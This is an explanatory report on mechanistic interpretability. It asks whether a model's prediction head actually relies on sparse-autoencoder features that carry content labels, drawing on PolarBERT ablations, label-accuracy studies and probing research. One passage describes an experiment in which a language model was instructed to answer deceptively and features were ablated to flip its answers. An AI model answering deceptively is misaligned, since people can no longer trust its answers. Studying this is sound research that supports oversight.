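# Does a model's prediction head rely on the features labelled as meaningful? Evidence with and without ablation

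## What does it mean for a prediction head to rely on a feature?

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages. The earlier stages convert the input, such as a text, an image or a sensor record, into a long list of numbers called the representation, or h. The final stage, called the prediction head or simply the head, is a function g that converts h into the output g(h), such as a class, a score or the next word. (Attention heads, which are components inside many language models, are something different.) Researchers can often find patterns in h that correspond to recognisable subject matter, but whether the head uses those patterns is a separate and harder question.

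In a classifier, the head turns h into one score per class. In a reward model, which developers use during training to grade another model's answers, it turns h into a single grade. In a language model, it turns h into a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Other heads estimate how far wrong a prediction is likely to be. Several heads can also share one representation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies two such heads in PolarBERT, a model of the light pulses that the IceCube detector records in Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, which one head converts into the direction of the neutrino. A second head, trained afterwards with the representation frozen, converts the same 256 numbers into an estimate of the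 first head's error.

A single number in h rarely has a tidy meaning, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of possible representations. A feature, in the sense needed here, is one such direction together with how strongly it is active on a given input. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

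h = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + e

The sum runs over every feature in the dictionary. The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, which is the same for every input. The number fᵢ is that feature's activation on a given input, and is zero for most features. The vector b is a constant, the SAE's output when no feature is active. The reconstruction error e is the part of h that these terms leave out. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1 to 15% of the variance for its SAEs on a small language model. The PolarBERT dictionary, which has 1,024 features with about 16 active on an average event, leaves out well under 1%.

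Each feature then gets a content label, such as "mentions a weapon", from a person, a program or a match with known data. A feature is contentful if its label names subject matter that ought to bear on the prediction, rather than format, length, position or overall magnitude. "Contentful" is not an established technical term. "Feature" is, but people who use it disagree about how much it implies. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. That is a reasonable ideal, but it would settle by definition part of what this report is trying to find out. The narrower sense, in which a feature is a direction and its activation, leaves open whether the head uses it.

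### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who finds a feature labelled "mentions a weapon" inside a threat detector will be tempted to conclude that the detector flags messages because they mention weapons. That conclusion needs all of the following:

- The content is decodable from the representation.
- The feature's label is accurate.
- The head's output depends on the feature.
- The head uses the feature on the inputs that matter, and in the way that the label suggests.

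Decodability is the easiest to show. A researcher collects representations, pairs each with the true value of some property, and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from h. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is decodable. However, Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. Probes can even extract a good deal of information from networks with randomised weights. Philosophers make much the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports two criteria of Harding's for representation, that the activations bear information about a property and that the system uses this information to perform its task.

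The accuracy of a label concerns one feature rather than the whole of h, so a property can be decodable from h even if no single feature can be accurately labelled with it. In PolarBERT, a linear probe separated events with large direction errors from those with small ones very well, but no individual feature passed the researchers' tests for that concept.

An accurate label doesn't establish whether a head relies on the feature. One PolarBERT feature is active on bright events with little noise-prone signal, and that association remained after Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched events on brightness, pulse count and other nuisance variables. Removing the feature changed the direction head's error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features that are active equally often. Removing it from the uncertainty head's input raised the predicted error by roughly a third. The feature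 and its label were the same in both tests, so whether a feature is "represented but not used" depends on the head.

A head can depend on a feature without using it in the way the feature's label suggests. The average activation of another PolarBERT feature rises steeply with the total light in the event, so "brightness" is the obvious label. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the direction head's error grew by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. The head therefore needs the feature, but not as a measure of brightness. Turning the feature up also made the predictions worse, and the error was lowest at the feature's ordinary value, which would be unlikely if the head were reading brightness from it. The researchers concluded that the feature keeps the representation well formed. Because it had also failed their tests of selectivity, they did not call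 it a brightness feature.

Confusing these claims is most harmful in an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) expect that understanding networks' internals will provide greater assurance and permit deployment in safety-critical settings. They also treat validation as a separate step, after breaking the network into parts and describing what the parts do. A company that defends its threat detector by pointing to a weapon feature has broken the network into parts and described one of them, but has not validated that description. If the head responds instead to some habit of writing that usually accompanies threats, the detector will pass its tests while the two occur together and fail when they don't. Barez and colleagues accordingly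 list several purposes that make it necessary to analyse internal mechanisms, including guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs.

### Reliance as a change in the output

To rely on a feature, for a head, is to give a different output when the feature changes and the rest of the representation stays fixed. Let f′ᵢ be the value that a researcher puts in place of fᵢ. The edited representation is

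h′ = h + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

and the head's reliance on feature i, for that input, is g(h) − g(h′). All the other features keep their activations, and the reconstruction error e stays where it was. When the replacement is zero, h′ is just h − fᵢdᵢ, the representation with the feature's contribution taken out. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, writes the effect as g(h − a) − g(h), where a is the contribution of the feature, which reverses the sign and leaves the size alone. Li edits a middle layer of an image model, so that g there stands for all the later layers. The definition works equally well in that case, though the result then concerns everything downstream of the edit and not the final stage by itself.

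The difference g(h) − g(h′) is meaningful only once the researcher states the replacement value, the set of inputs and the output measure.

A linear head shows why the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose g(h) = w·h + k, where w is a vector of weights and k a constant. The difference is then (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)(w·dᵢ), the change in the activation times the weight the head gives to that direction. If that weight is 2 and the activation is 3, replacing the activation with zero gives a reliance of 6, while replacing it with an average value of 2.5 gives 1. Both results are valid, because zero represents an absent feature and the average represents a feature at its typical level. A value from another input provides a specific contrast. Marks and colleagues use such a contrast when they insert activations from "The teachers" into the model's processing of "The teacher" and measure how far its preference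 moves between "are" and "is". This isolates grammatical number, whereas setting the same activations to zero would also remove any other information they carry.

Statisticians faced the same choice earlier, with input variables rather than internal features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" as the expected loss after replacing a variable's value with one from an unrelated case, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) describes two alternatives. The conditional version takes the replacement only from cases that match on the other variables, and the worst-case version uses whichever value does the most harm. These measures can give very different results. If the other variables almost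 determine the one being tested, a conditional replacement will nearly always equal the original, so the measured reliance will be small no matter how much weight the model gives the variable.

The choice of inputs matters most for features that are rarely active. PolarBERT's bright-clean feature fires on about 14% of events. Setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 86%, where it is already zero, so the average effect over all events is about a seventh of the average over events where it fires. For a feature that fires on one message in ten thousand, the overall average would be close to zero even if the feature determined the outcome every time it fired. An average over all inputs can support a claim about typical behaviour, but a claim about rare and dangerous messages needs a set of inputs that contains them.

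Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) state their output measure clearly in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer deceptively about factual statements, and measured the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". They then removed groups of features and counted how often this margin changed sign. Removing features that ranked highly both in a truth probe's weights and in the model's own sensitivity flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only in the probe and 1% for random ones. This count misses changes that don't cross zero, such as a margin falling from 3 to 1. A flip also doesn't necessarily make an answer correct. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, and the model became no more truthful. The whole experiment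 used the deceptive instruction, so the 27% figure may not hold for a model asked to be honest.

A raw effect also has to be compared with a reference to judge its size. In PolarBERT, replacing the entire representation with its average moved the predicted direction by 56.4 degrees. By comparison, a 15-degree effect from a single feature is large and a 0.03-degree effect is negligible.

### A head with two features

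In an invented example, a detector flags threatening messages using a representation with two features, each either on (1) or off (0). Feature c is labelled "mentions a weapon" and feature s is labelled "written in capitals", and both labels are correct. The representation is h = b + c·d₁ + s·d₂, with no reconstruction error. Each feature is on in half of all messages, and they have the same value in 90% of messages. The head ignores c, computes 4s − 2, and flags a message when the result is positive.

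| Message | Share of messages | c | s | Output | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, capitals | 45% | 1 | 1 | +2 | yes |
| Weapon, no capitals | 5% | 1 | 0 | −2 | no |
| No weapon, capitals | 5% | 0 | 1 | +2 | yes |
| No weapon, no capitals | 45% | 0 | 0 | −2 | no |

This happens with real classifiers. Marks and colleagues trained one to distinguish two professions, using data in which one profession was all male and the other all female. On balanced data, where gender did not predict profession, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. They could detect this because they had a balanced test set and knew which two properties to compare.

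An inspector of the threat detector may have neither advantage. The weapon feature is meaningful and its label is accurate. It is on in 90% of the flagged messages and only 10% of the others, roughly as one would hope if the detector worked as intended. It is unclear what evidence, other than the formula 4s − 2 itself, would show that the head ignores this feature.

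## What does a content label on a feature establish?

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features without labels. Researchers label them mainly by having a language model summarise the texts that activate a feature, by measuring how closely its activation follows a known property, or by comparing its direction with one whose meaning is known. Each method describes the inputs that activate the feature, without involving the prediction head.

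### How a feature gets its label

Automated labelling is common because nobody can read through examples for tens of thousands of features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to briefly describe what the passages had in common. They then assembled 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. A separate GPT-4o-mini received the description and predicted which passages activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so a useless label scores about 0.5.

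Other scoring methods differ in what the judge has to predict. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses fuzzing, which takes less compute. A program marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides from the label whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

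When researchers know which inputs have a property, they can directly measure how strongly a feature is associated with it. One measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the feature is more active on a random input with the property than on a random input without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no association and 1 means perfect separation. Another measure, enrichment, is the share of inputs activating the feature that have the property, divided by the share of all inputs that have it.

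A feature can have high enrichment for a label even if it doesn't fire on most of the messages the label describes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages mention a weapon, and an on-off feature fires on 50 messages, including 15 of those 20. Of the messages that activate it, 30% mention a weapon, compared with 2% overall, so its enrichment is 15. Its AUROC is 0.86. Another feature fires on two messages, both about weapons. Its enrichment is 50, but its AUROC is 0.55 because it misses the other 18.

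A large dictionary also makes good associations easy to find, because among so many features some will match a property by chance. Korznikov and colleagues searched 73,728 features for the one that best predicted each of several known properties, such as a text's sentiment or language. The chosen features had an average accuracy of 0.70 both in an ordinary SAE and in one whose feature directions stayed fixed at random values throughout training.

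Geometric matching uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), for example, compares features with the direction that a probe has learnt. The probe learnt its direction from labelled inputs, so a close match extends the probe's evidence about inputs to the feature but gives no evidence about the prediction head.

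Researchers can test geometric matching on artificial data, where they know the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues built representations of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variance. They recovered the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. An SAE can evidently reconstruct a representation quite well even when its features differ from the directions that generated the representation.

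### How accurate are the labels?

A label that summarises a feature's top examples will fit those examples. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the evidence for SAE features, calls this circular. It adds that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays off for sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases.

In an early test against wider evidence, labels often misdescribed what activated their neurons. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of these labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had another model write sentences containing expressions that each label covers, and searched a large corpus for other text that activates the neuron. On average, the neurons fired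 on 64% of the expressions their labels covered, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted the label. The simulation scores were almost uncorrelated with these results (−0.1).

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how a high score can mislead. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", and random passages rarely contain "2001". If one in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake is about 0.5%.

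Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons chosen by their labels affect the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The capital of Canada is". They took neurons with location labels, replaced their activations with those from a prompt about another country, and measured how often the answer changed to match that country. On most tasks, except numerical ones, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons whose activity correlated well with the relevant words changed it much more often, though it took hundreds of them. Evidence about which inputs activate a neuron can therefore help to locate causally important neurons, even where the written labels don't.

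SAE features can have inaccurate labels too. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes 10 similar ones. The researchers then count how many of the new passages activate the feature. They found that some features with clear meanings activate on only a moderate or small share of them. If the weapon feature were this unreliable, its failure to activate would be poor evidence that a message mentions no weapon.

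Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, ran a more demanding test on features that earlier researchers associated with reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. The average difference for these features ranged from about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which by convention is a medium to large effect.

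They then inserted a few words or short phrases that strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45–90% of the features. They counted rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations and classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result more likely. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range falls to 23–66%. Even at this threshold, isolated words strongly activate many features that researchers would otherwise have taken for signs of reasoning.

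For the features that didn't respond, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It examined what activated a feature, proposed a pattern that might explain it, and wrote texts that contained either the pattern or reasoning, but not both. One was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. Others reworded real reasoning without changing its meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds per feature, none of the 248 features they examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

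The zero partly reflects a strict standard, because a search with ten rounds to find a few exceptions might also reject labels that are good enough for most purposes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would track it. But their results show that a large difference in activation between reasoning and other text isn't enough to justify the label "reasoning".

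Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of how SAEs work. Training penalises active features, so small activations tend to disappear. Suppose a stock word such as "wait" in reasoning text adds 1 along one direction. The substance of the reasoning has the same total size, but it varies from text to text and spreads over 100 directions, typically with about 0.1 in each. A penalty that takes 0.25 off every activation leaves the stock word at 0.75 and reduces nearly everything else to zero. By their formula, less than 1.5% of the squared size of the substance would survive. The remaining feature would separate reasoning from other text very well, but it would do so by detecting "wait".

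### Labels on a model that has learnt nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether good labels require a trained model. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting representations and labelled the features automatically. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained version, but the gap was wider in small models. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

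This suggests that many accurate labels describe regularities in the text that even a random network preserves in its representation. A feature that fires whenever a particular word appears may be labelled correctly even in a model that predicts text very badly. In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract content, while features in the randomised models tended to remain tied to one or a few tokens. The average label score doesn't capture this difference.

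Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which still left considerable room for learning. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same type. When the researchers instead chose random patterns for each feature to respond to and kept them fixed, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore measure something, but a high average can't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and suggest that clearly beating the random versions would be better evidence.

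### Labels for the effect on the output

Some labels describe what a feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, produced such labels in two ways. One multiplies the feature's direction by the weights of the language model's head and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other sets the feature to a high value on random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. In both cases, a language model then summarises the list as a description.

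One of their features fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war in the output. Together the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Describing this feature fully takes both an input-side label for when it fires and an output-side label for what it adds to the output.

To test output-side accuracy, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the labelled feature and two random ones, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Generally, output-side labels did better on this test, while labels from activating examples better predicted which inputs activate a feature. Combinations usually did best on both. On the output test, though, they reached only about 66% for features in the main representation that passes from layer to layer,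 and 45–50% for features in the output of individual layers.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41%. For 23% they described different but complementary aspects, for another 23% the output-side label was a broader version of the other, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among ordinary labels.

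Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the head's weights associate most strongly with a feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear among those 20. The output score is how much the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens rises when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt. In two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, features in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In late layers the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

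A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the topic of the model's text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A "hair" feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Activating examples alone would have given a reader no reason to expect the "hair" feature to be more useful for changing what the model writes.

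This matters for steering, in which researchers amplify a feature to push a model's output towards some content. Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold over figures that other researchers had published. In their own rerun without the filter, the steering score was already higher than those figures, and filtering still raised it from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* likewise concludes that association scores alone are a poor way to choose features for steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first selects 300 features that fire more often on prompts for the task than on neutral ones, then discards any whose amplification barely changes the output.

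An output-side label is closer to evidence of reliance, but it usually describes the effect of amplifying a feature well beyond its normal level. At that normal level, the feature's activation might be too small to matter. Amplification can also change the output without confirming the label. When Ma and colleagues amplified a supposed reasoning feature, accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 37.9% to 13.6%. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in some general way, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning.

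### What a better label would add

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these criticisms apply to weak labels, and that researchers know how to produce stronger ones. They can score a label on data not used to choose it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) partly did this by recomputing scores on random passages only, and concluded that the high scores were not an artefact of the top examples. Researchers can also compare inputs matched on length, style and other nuisance variables. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this for PolarBERT, using separate data to discover concepts and to confirm them. In the threat detector, comparing messages with the same capitalisation would show whether the weapon feature responds to weapons or to capitals.

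Replication across SAEs is a further check, because a feature that appears in only one SAE may be an accident of its training. Mechanistic Validity argues that agreement between separately trained SAEs is low for most features and better for strong ones. Two features can share a direction and a label but differ in when and how strongly they fire, so removing them may affect the output differently. Li pairs features from two SAEs by the similarity of their directions, then tests separately whether removing the partner has the same effect on the output. Li also tries replacements built from several features, since one SAE may use several features to represent what another represents with one.

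If a label passed all these checks, we could be much more confident that the feature responds to weapons and that this isn't a quirk of one dataset or dictionary. But even if the feature were active on every message that mentions a weapon and on no others, the label would establish only how the activation depends on the input. Whether the prediction head relies on the feature also depends on the head, and the label is compatible with any head.

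If the invented detector's head computed 4c − 2 instead of 4s − 2, it would rely entirely on the weapon feature. This change would not affect any activating example, AUROC, enrichment or cosine similarity with a probe. More evidence of this kind could make the label more certain, but it would not help show which head the detector has.

If developers trained the representation and the head together, that may be an indirect reason to expect the head to use the weapon feature, since training tends to strengthen content that improves predictions. But the same reasoning would apply to the capitals feature, which predicts threats just as well if the training messages resemble those in the example. Even if the head does use the weapon feature, a perfect input-side label doesn't show whether mentioning a weapon raises or lowers the score, by how much, or whether the effect is ever large enough to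 change which messages the detector flags.

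## Can a head ignore content that its representation carries?

A head can ignore content that its representation carries, and PolarBERT's direction head is a well-tested example. It receives only the representation's 256 numbers, so no other path through the network can compensate for an edit to them. Several other experiments seem to show the same thing, but in some of them the SAE explains the result rather than the head.

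### One representation, two heads

PolarBERT first learnt to fill in hidden parts of an event and to estimate the event's total light. Further training then adjusted the network and the direction head together to predict where the neutrino came from. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues froze the resulting representation before they trained the uncertainty head, so this head did not influence what the 256 numbers contain.

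The researchers trained an SAE on about 750,000 simulated events without giving it any labels. They kept separate events for finding concepts, confirming them and testing interventions, so a feature that fitted one set by luck had to fit again on events that played no part in its selection. Each feature could pass up to three stages:

- A feature is a candidate for a concept if it separates events with the concept from events without it, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery events.
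- A candidate is validated if it also separates them on new events, and among events that match on the number of pulses, the total light, the number of fully recorded pulses and the neutrino's true direction.
- A validated feature is causal for a particular head if removing it changes that head's output by more than a fixed minimum, and by clearly more than 20 matched controls do.

For each matched control, the researchers removed another feature that fires about equally often. An effect counts as clearly larger than the controls' if it lies at least two standard deviations from their average. The minimum effect is 0.05 degrees of error for the direction head and 0.02 in predicted log error for the uncertainty head. The direction head's error must also grow more on events with the concept than on events without it. The researchers set these thresholds before the evaluation.

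The bright-clean feature passed validation, with an AUROC of 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. Removing it raised the direction head's average error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the matched controls, so the feature is not causal for this head. Removing it also raised the uncertainty head's predicted error by roughly a third. This is a rise of 0.31 in that head's output, which is the logarithm of one plus the predicted error in degrees. For comparison, replacing the whole representation with its mean shifts the uncertainty head's output by 0.85 and moves the predicted direction by 56.4 degrees.

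To check whether these results depended on one SAE's training run, the researchers trained four dictionaries from different random seeds and looked for the feature with the same role in each.

| Dictionary | Bright-clean feature passed every matched comparison | Change in direction error on removal | Change in predicted log error on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | yes | +0.034° | +0.31 |
| Seed 2 | no | +0.029° | +0.19 |
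| Seed 3 | yes | −0.039° | +0.30 |
| Seed 4 | yes | −0.011° | +0.61 |

The effect on the direction head is tiny in all four dictionaries, and its sign varies. The effect on the uncertainty head is always positive and far above the minimum, although its size varies threefold. The conclusion therefore seems reliable, but a figure such as 0.31 applies to only one dictionary.

The 0.034 degrees is a change in average error, while the 56.4 degrees is how far the prediction itself moved. If an edit moved half the predictions closer to the truth and half further away, the average error could stay the same even though the head responded strongly. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe the predicted direction as essentially unchanged, but the average distance the predictions moved would be more direct evidence for this.

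The edit also rebuilds the representation from the SAE's features, which discards the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. This step alone changes the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average. The matched controls go through the same step, so they are a better comparison than the unedited model.

### Could the direction head get the same content elsewhere?

If several features carry the same content, removing one may have no effect even though the head uses the content. To test this, the researchers grouped features by how their average activation changes as the share of noise-prone pulses rises. In the main dictionary, 194 features become steadily less active, and removing them all together reduced the direction head's error by 0.020 degrees. Another 135 become steadily more active, and removing those together reduced it by 0.008 degrees.

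The result for the 194 features held in three of the four dictionaries. In the fourth, removing the corresponding group changed the output by about 10 degrees. The researchers attribute this change to one feature in the group, which helps hold the representation together and had not passed validation as a sign of clean events.

They also tried adding content instead of removing it. They copied activations typical of clean events into noisy events and vice versa, and swapped brightness-related activations between bright and dim events. None of these edits affected the direction head more than the matched controls did.

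The SAE may also describe the representation in the wrong terms for this head. An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild h, and a direction in h that matters greatly to the head may contribute little to that goal. The researchers therefore trained other dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output, two of them with this goal alone. Those two contained 16 and 11 features whose removal changed the output, but none of these features passed validation for any tested concept, and neither dictionary had a recognisable bright-clean feature.

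Two more dictionaries had to both preserve the output and rebuild the representation. Each contained a bright-clean feature, with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88, and six features that affected the direction head. In both dictionaries, the bright-clean feature was not among the six. This is stronger evidence than the original removal because both kinds of feature appear in the same dictionary and are distinct.

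The edits changed the uncertainty head's output considerably, so they were not too weak to have any effect.

The evidence that the direction head ignores these particular SAE features is stronger than the evidence that it ignores brightness and noise altogether. A linear probe recovers total light from the representation accurately (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be perfect), and removing a group of SAE features may not remove everything such a probe can use. Amnesic probing is designed to remove all the information a probe can find, but the tests did not include a removal of that kind.

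### A feature that matters without a good label

The direction head does depend heavily on the brightness-support feature, which keeps the representation well formed. Removing it adds 10.9 to 15.0 degrees of error. Removing the corresponding features in the four dictionaries adds 11.6 to 14.8 degrees across both kinds of event, and raising or lowering the activation increases the error in every dictionary.

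This feature did not pass validation. Its average activation follows total light, but activation varies so much between individual events that it separates the brightest fifth from the dimmest fifth barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Of the features named in the final layer, the one that matters most to the direction head therefore has the least evidence for its label. A researcher who ablated only validated features would have missed it.

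The uncertainty head responds differently. Its predicted error moves steadily in one direction as the feature's activation changes, which would be expected if the head used the feature as a measurement. This pattern appeared in three of the four dictionaries. In the fourth, two features share the role, and the pattern appeared when the researchers changed both together.

### What the direction head responds to

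The researchers also asked which directions in the representation the head is most sensitive to, whether or not an SAE feature lies along them. For event i, the Jacobian Jᵢ is a table of slopes that gives the approximate effect of a small change v in the representation:

g(hᵢ + v) − g(hᵢ) ≈ Jᵢv

A predicted direction, like a point on a sphere, can vary in only two independent ways. For any one event, therefore, at least 254 of the 256 independent directions in the representation have no effect on the prediction, to a first approximation. Any head with a small output must be insensitive to most small changes in a large representation. But the directions that matter can differ between events, so the head doesn't necessarily ignore the same content for every event.

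To find directions that matter across events, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues averaged the squared effect over n = 8,000 events:

S(v) = (1/n) Σ ‖Jᵢv‖²

One direction accounts for 98% of the total sensitivity. Repeating the calculation on separate events gave a direction 5.6 degrees away from the first, whereas two random directions in a space of this size are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Moving the representation along the most sensitive directions changed the predictions.

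This main axis does not match any named concept. Its cosine similarity with every validated feature is at most 0.15 in absolute value, and its similarity with a probe for total light is at most 0.1. Random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.06, so these values are barely distinguishable from chance. The axis is more similar to the two directions along which the representation varies most (0.62 and 0.52), but coincides with neither.

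The 98% figure can easily mislead because events to which the head is highly sensitive dominate the average. For the median event, the axis explains 0% of the head's sensitivity. Suppose one event in ten has a squared sensitivity of 100 along the axis, and the other nine each have 0.1 along some other direction. The axis then accounts for 99% of the total but none of the sensitivity in nine of the ten events. The researchers therefore treat the axis as a summary of where sensitivity concentrates, rather than as a direction that every prediction depends on.

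The uncertainty head is much more uniform. Its main axis accounts for 78% of the total sensitivity and 77% in the median event. This axis is closest to the direction of a probe for angular error.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that whether content is "represented but not used" depends on both the representation and the particular head. An ablation result therefore doesn't carry over when a developer attaches a new head to the same representation or retrains the existing one.

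### Why would a representation carry unused content?

Estimating total light was one of PolarBERT's original tasks, and before the network learnt to predict directions, a linear probe could recover total light with an R² of 0.997. After training on directions, the R² was 0.960. The content was thus left over from earlier training, and the new task made it only slightly harder to recover.

A representation can also carry content that no task has needed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense can't help with this task, because it is the same in every example. A probe could still tell past from present in the networks' representations of other sentences with 78–83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes scored about the same on networks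 trained on a mixture of tenses.

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell to 61–63%. They also used an artificial task in which only the first letter of each string affected the answer, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why networks keep it.

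These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues didn't edit the representations, so the experiments don't show that the head ignores the property. A head trained only on past-tense sentences was never trained to ignore tense, and might respond arbitrarily to a present-tense sentence.

An earlier dispute concerned individual units in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one class of image:

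selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and b is its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from removing a unit was 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classifies small colour photographs. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that selectivity for features might behave differently.

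Part of the later disagreement came from the choice of output measure. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some units matter for particular classes but have little effect on overall accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) explains that this can happen because losses on some classes cancel gains on others. It also presents evidence that selective units are important early in training, so a unit that does little in a finished network may have helped the network learn. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that if several units do the same job, removing one can make all of them look unimportant.

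### Inert features that do not show an inattentive head

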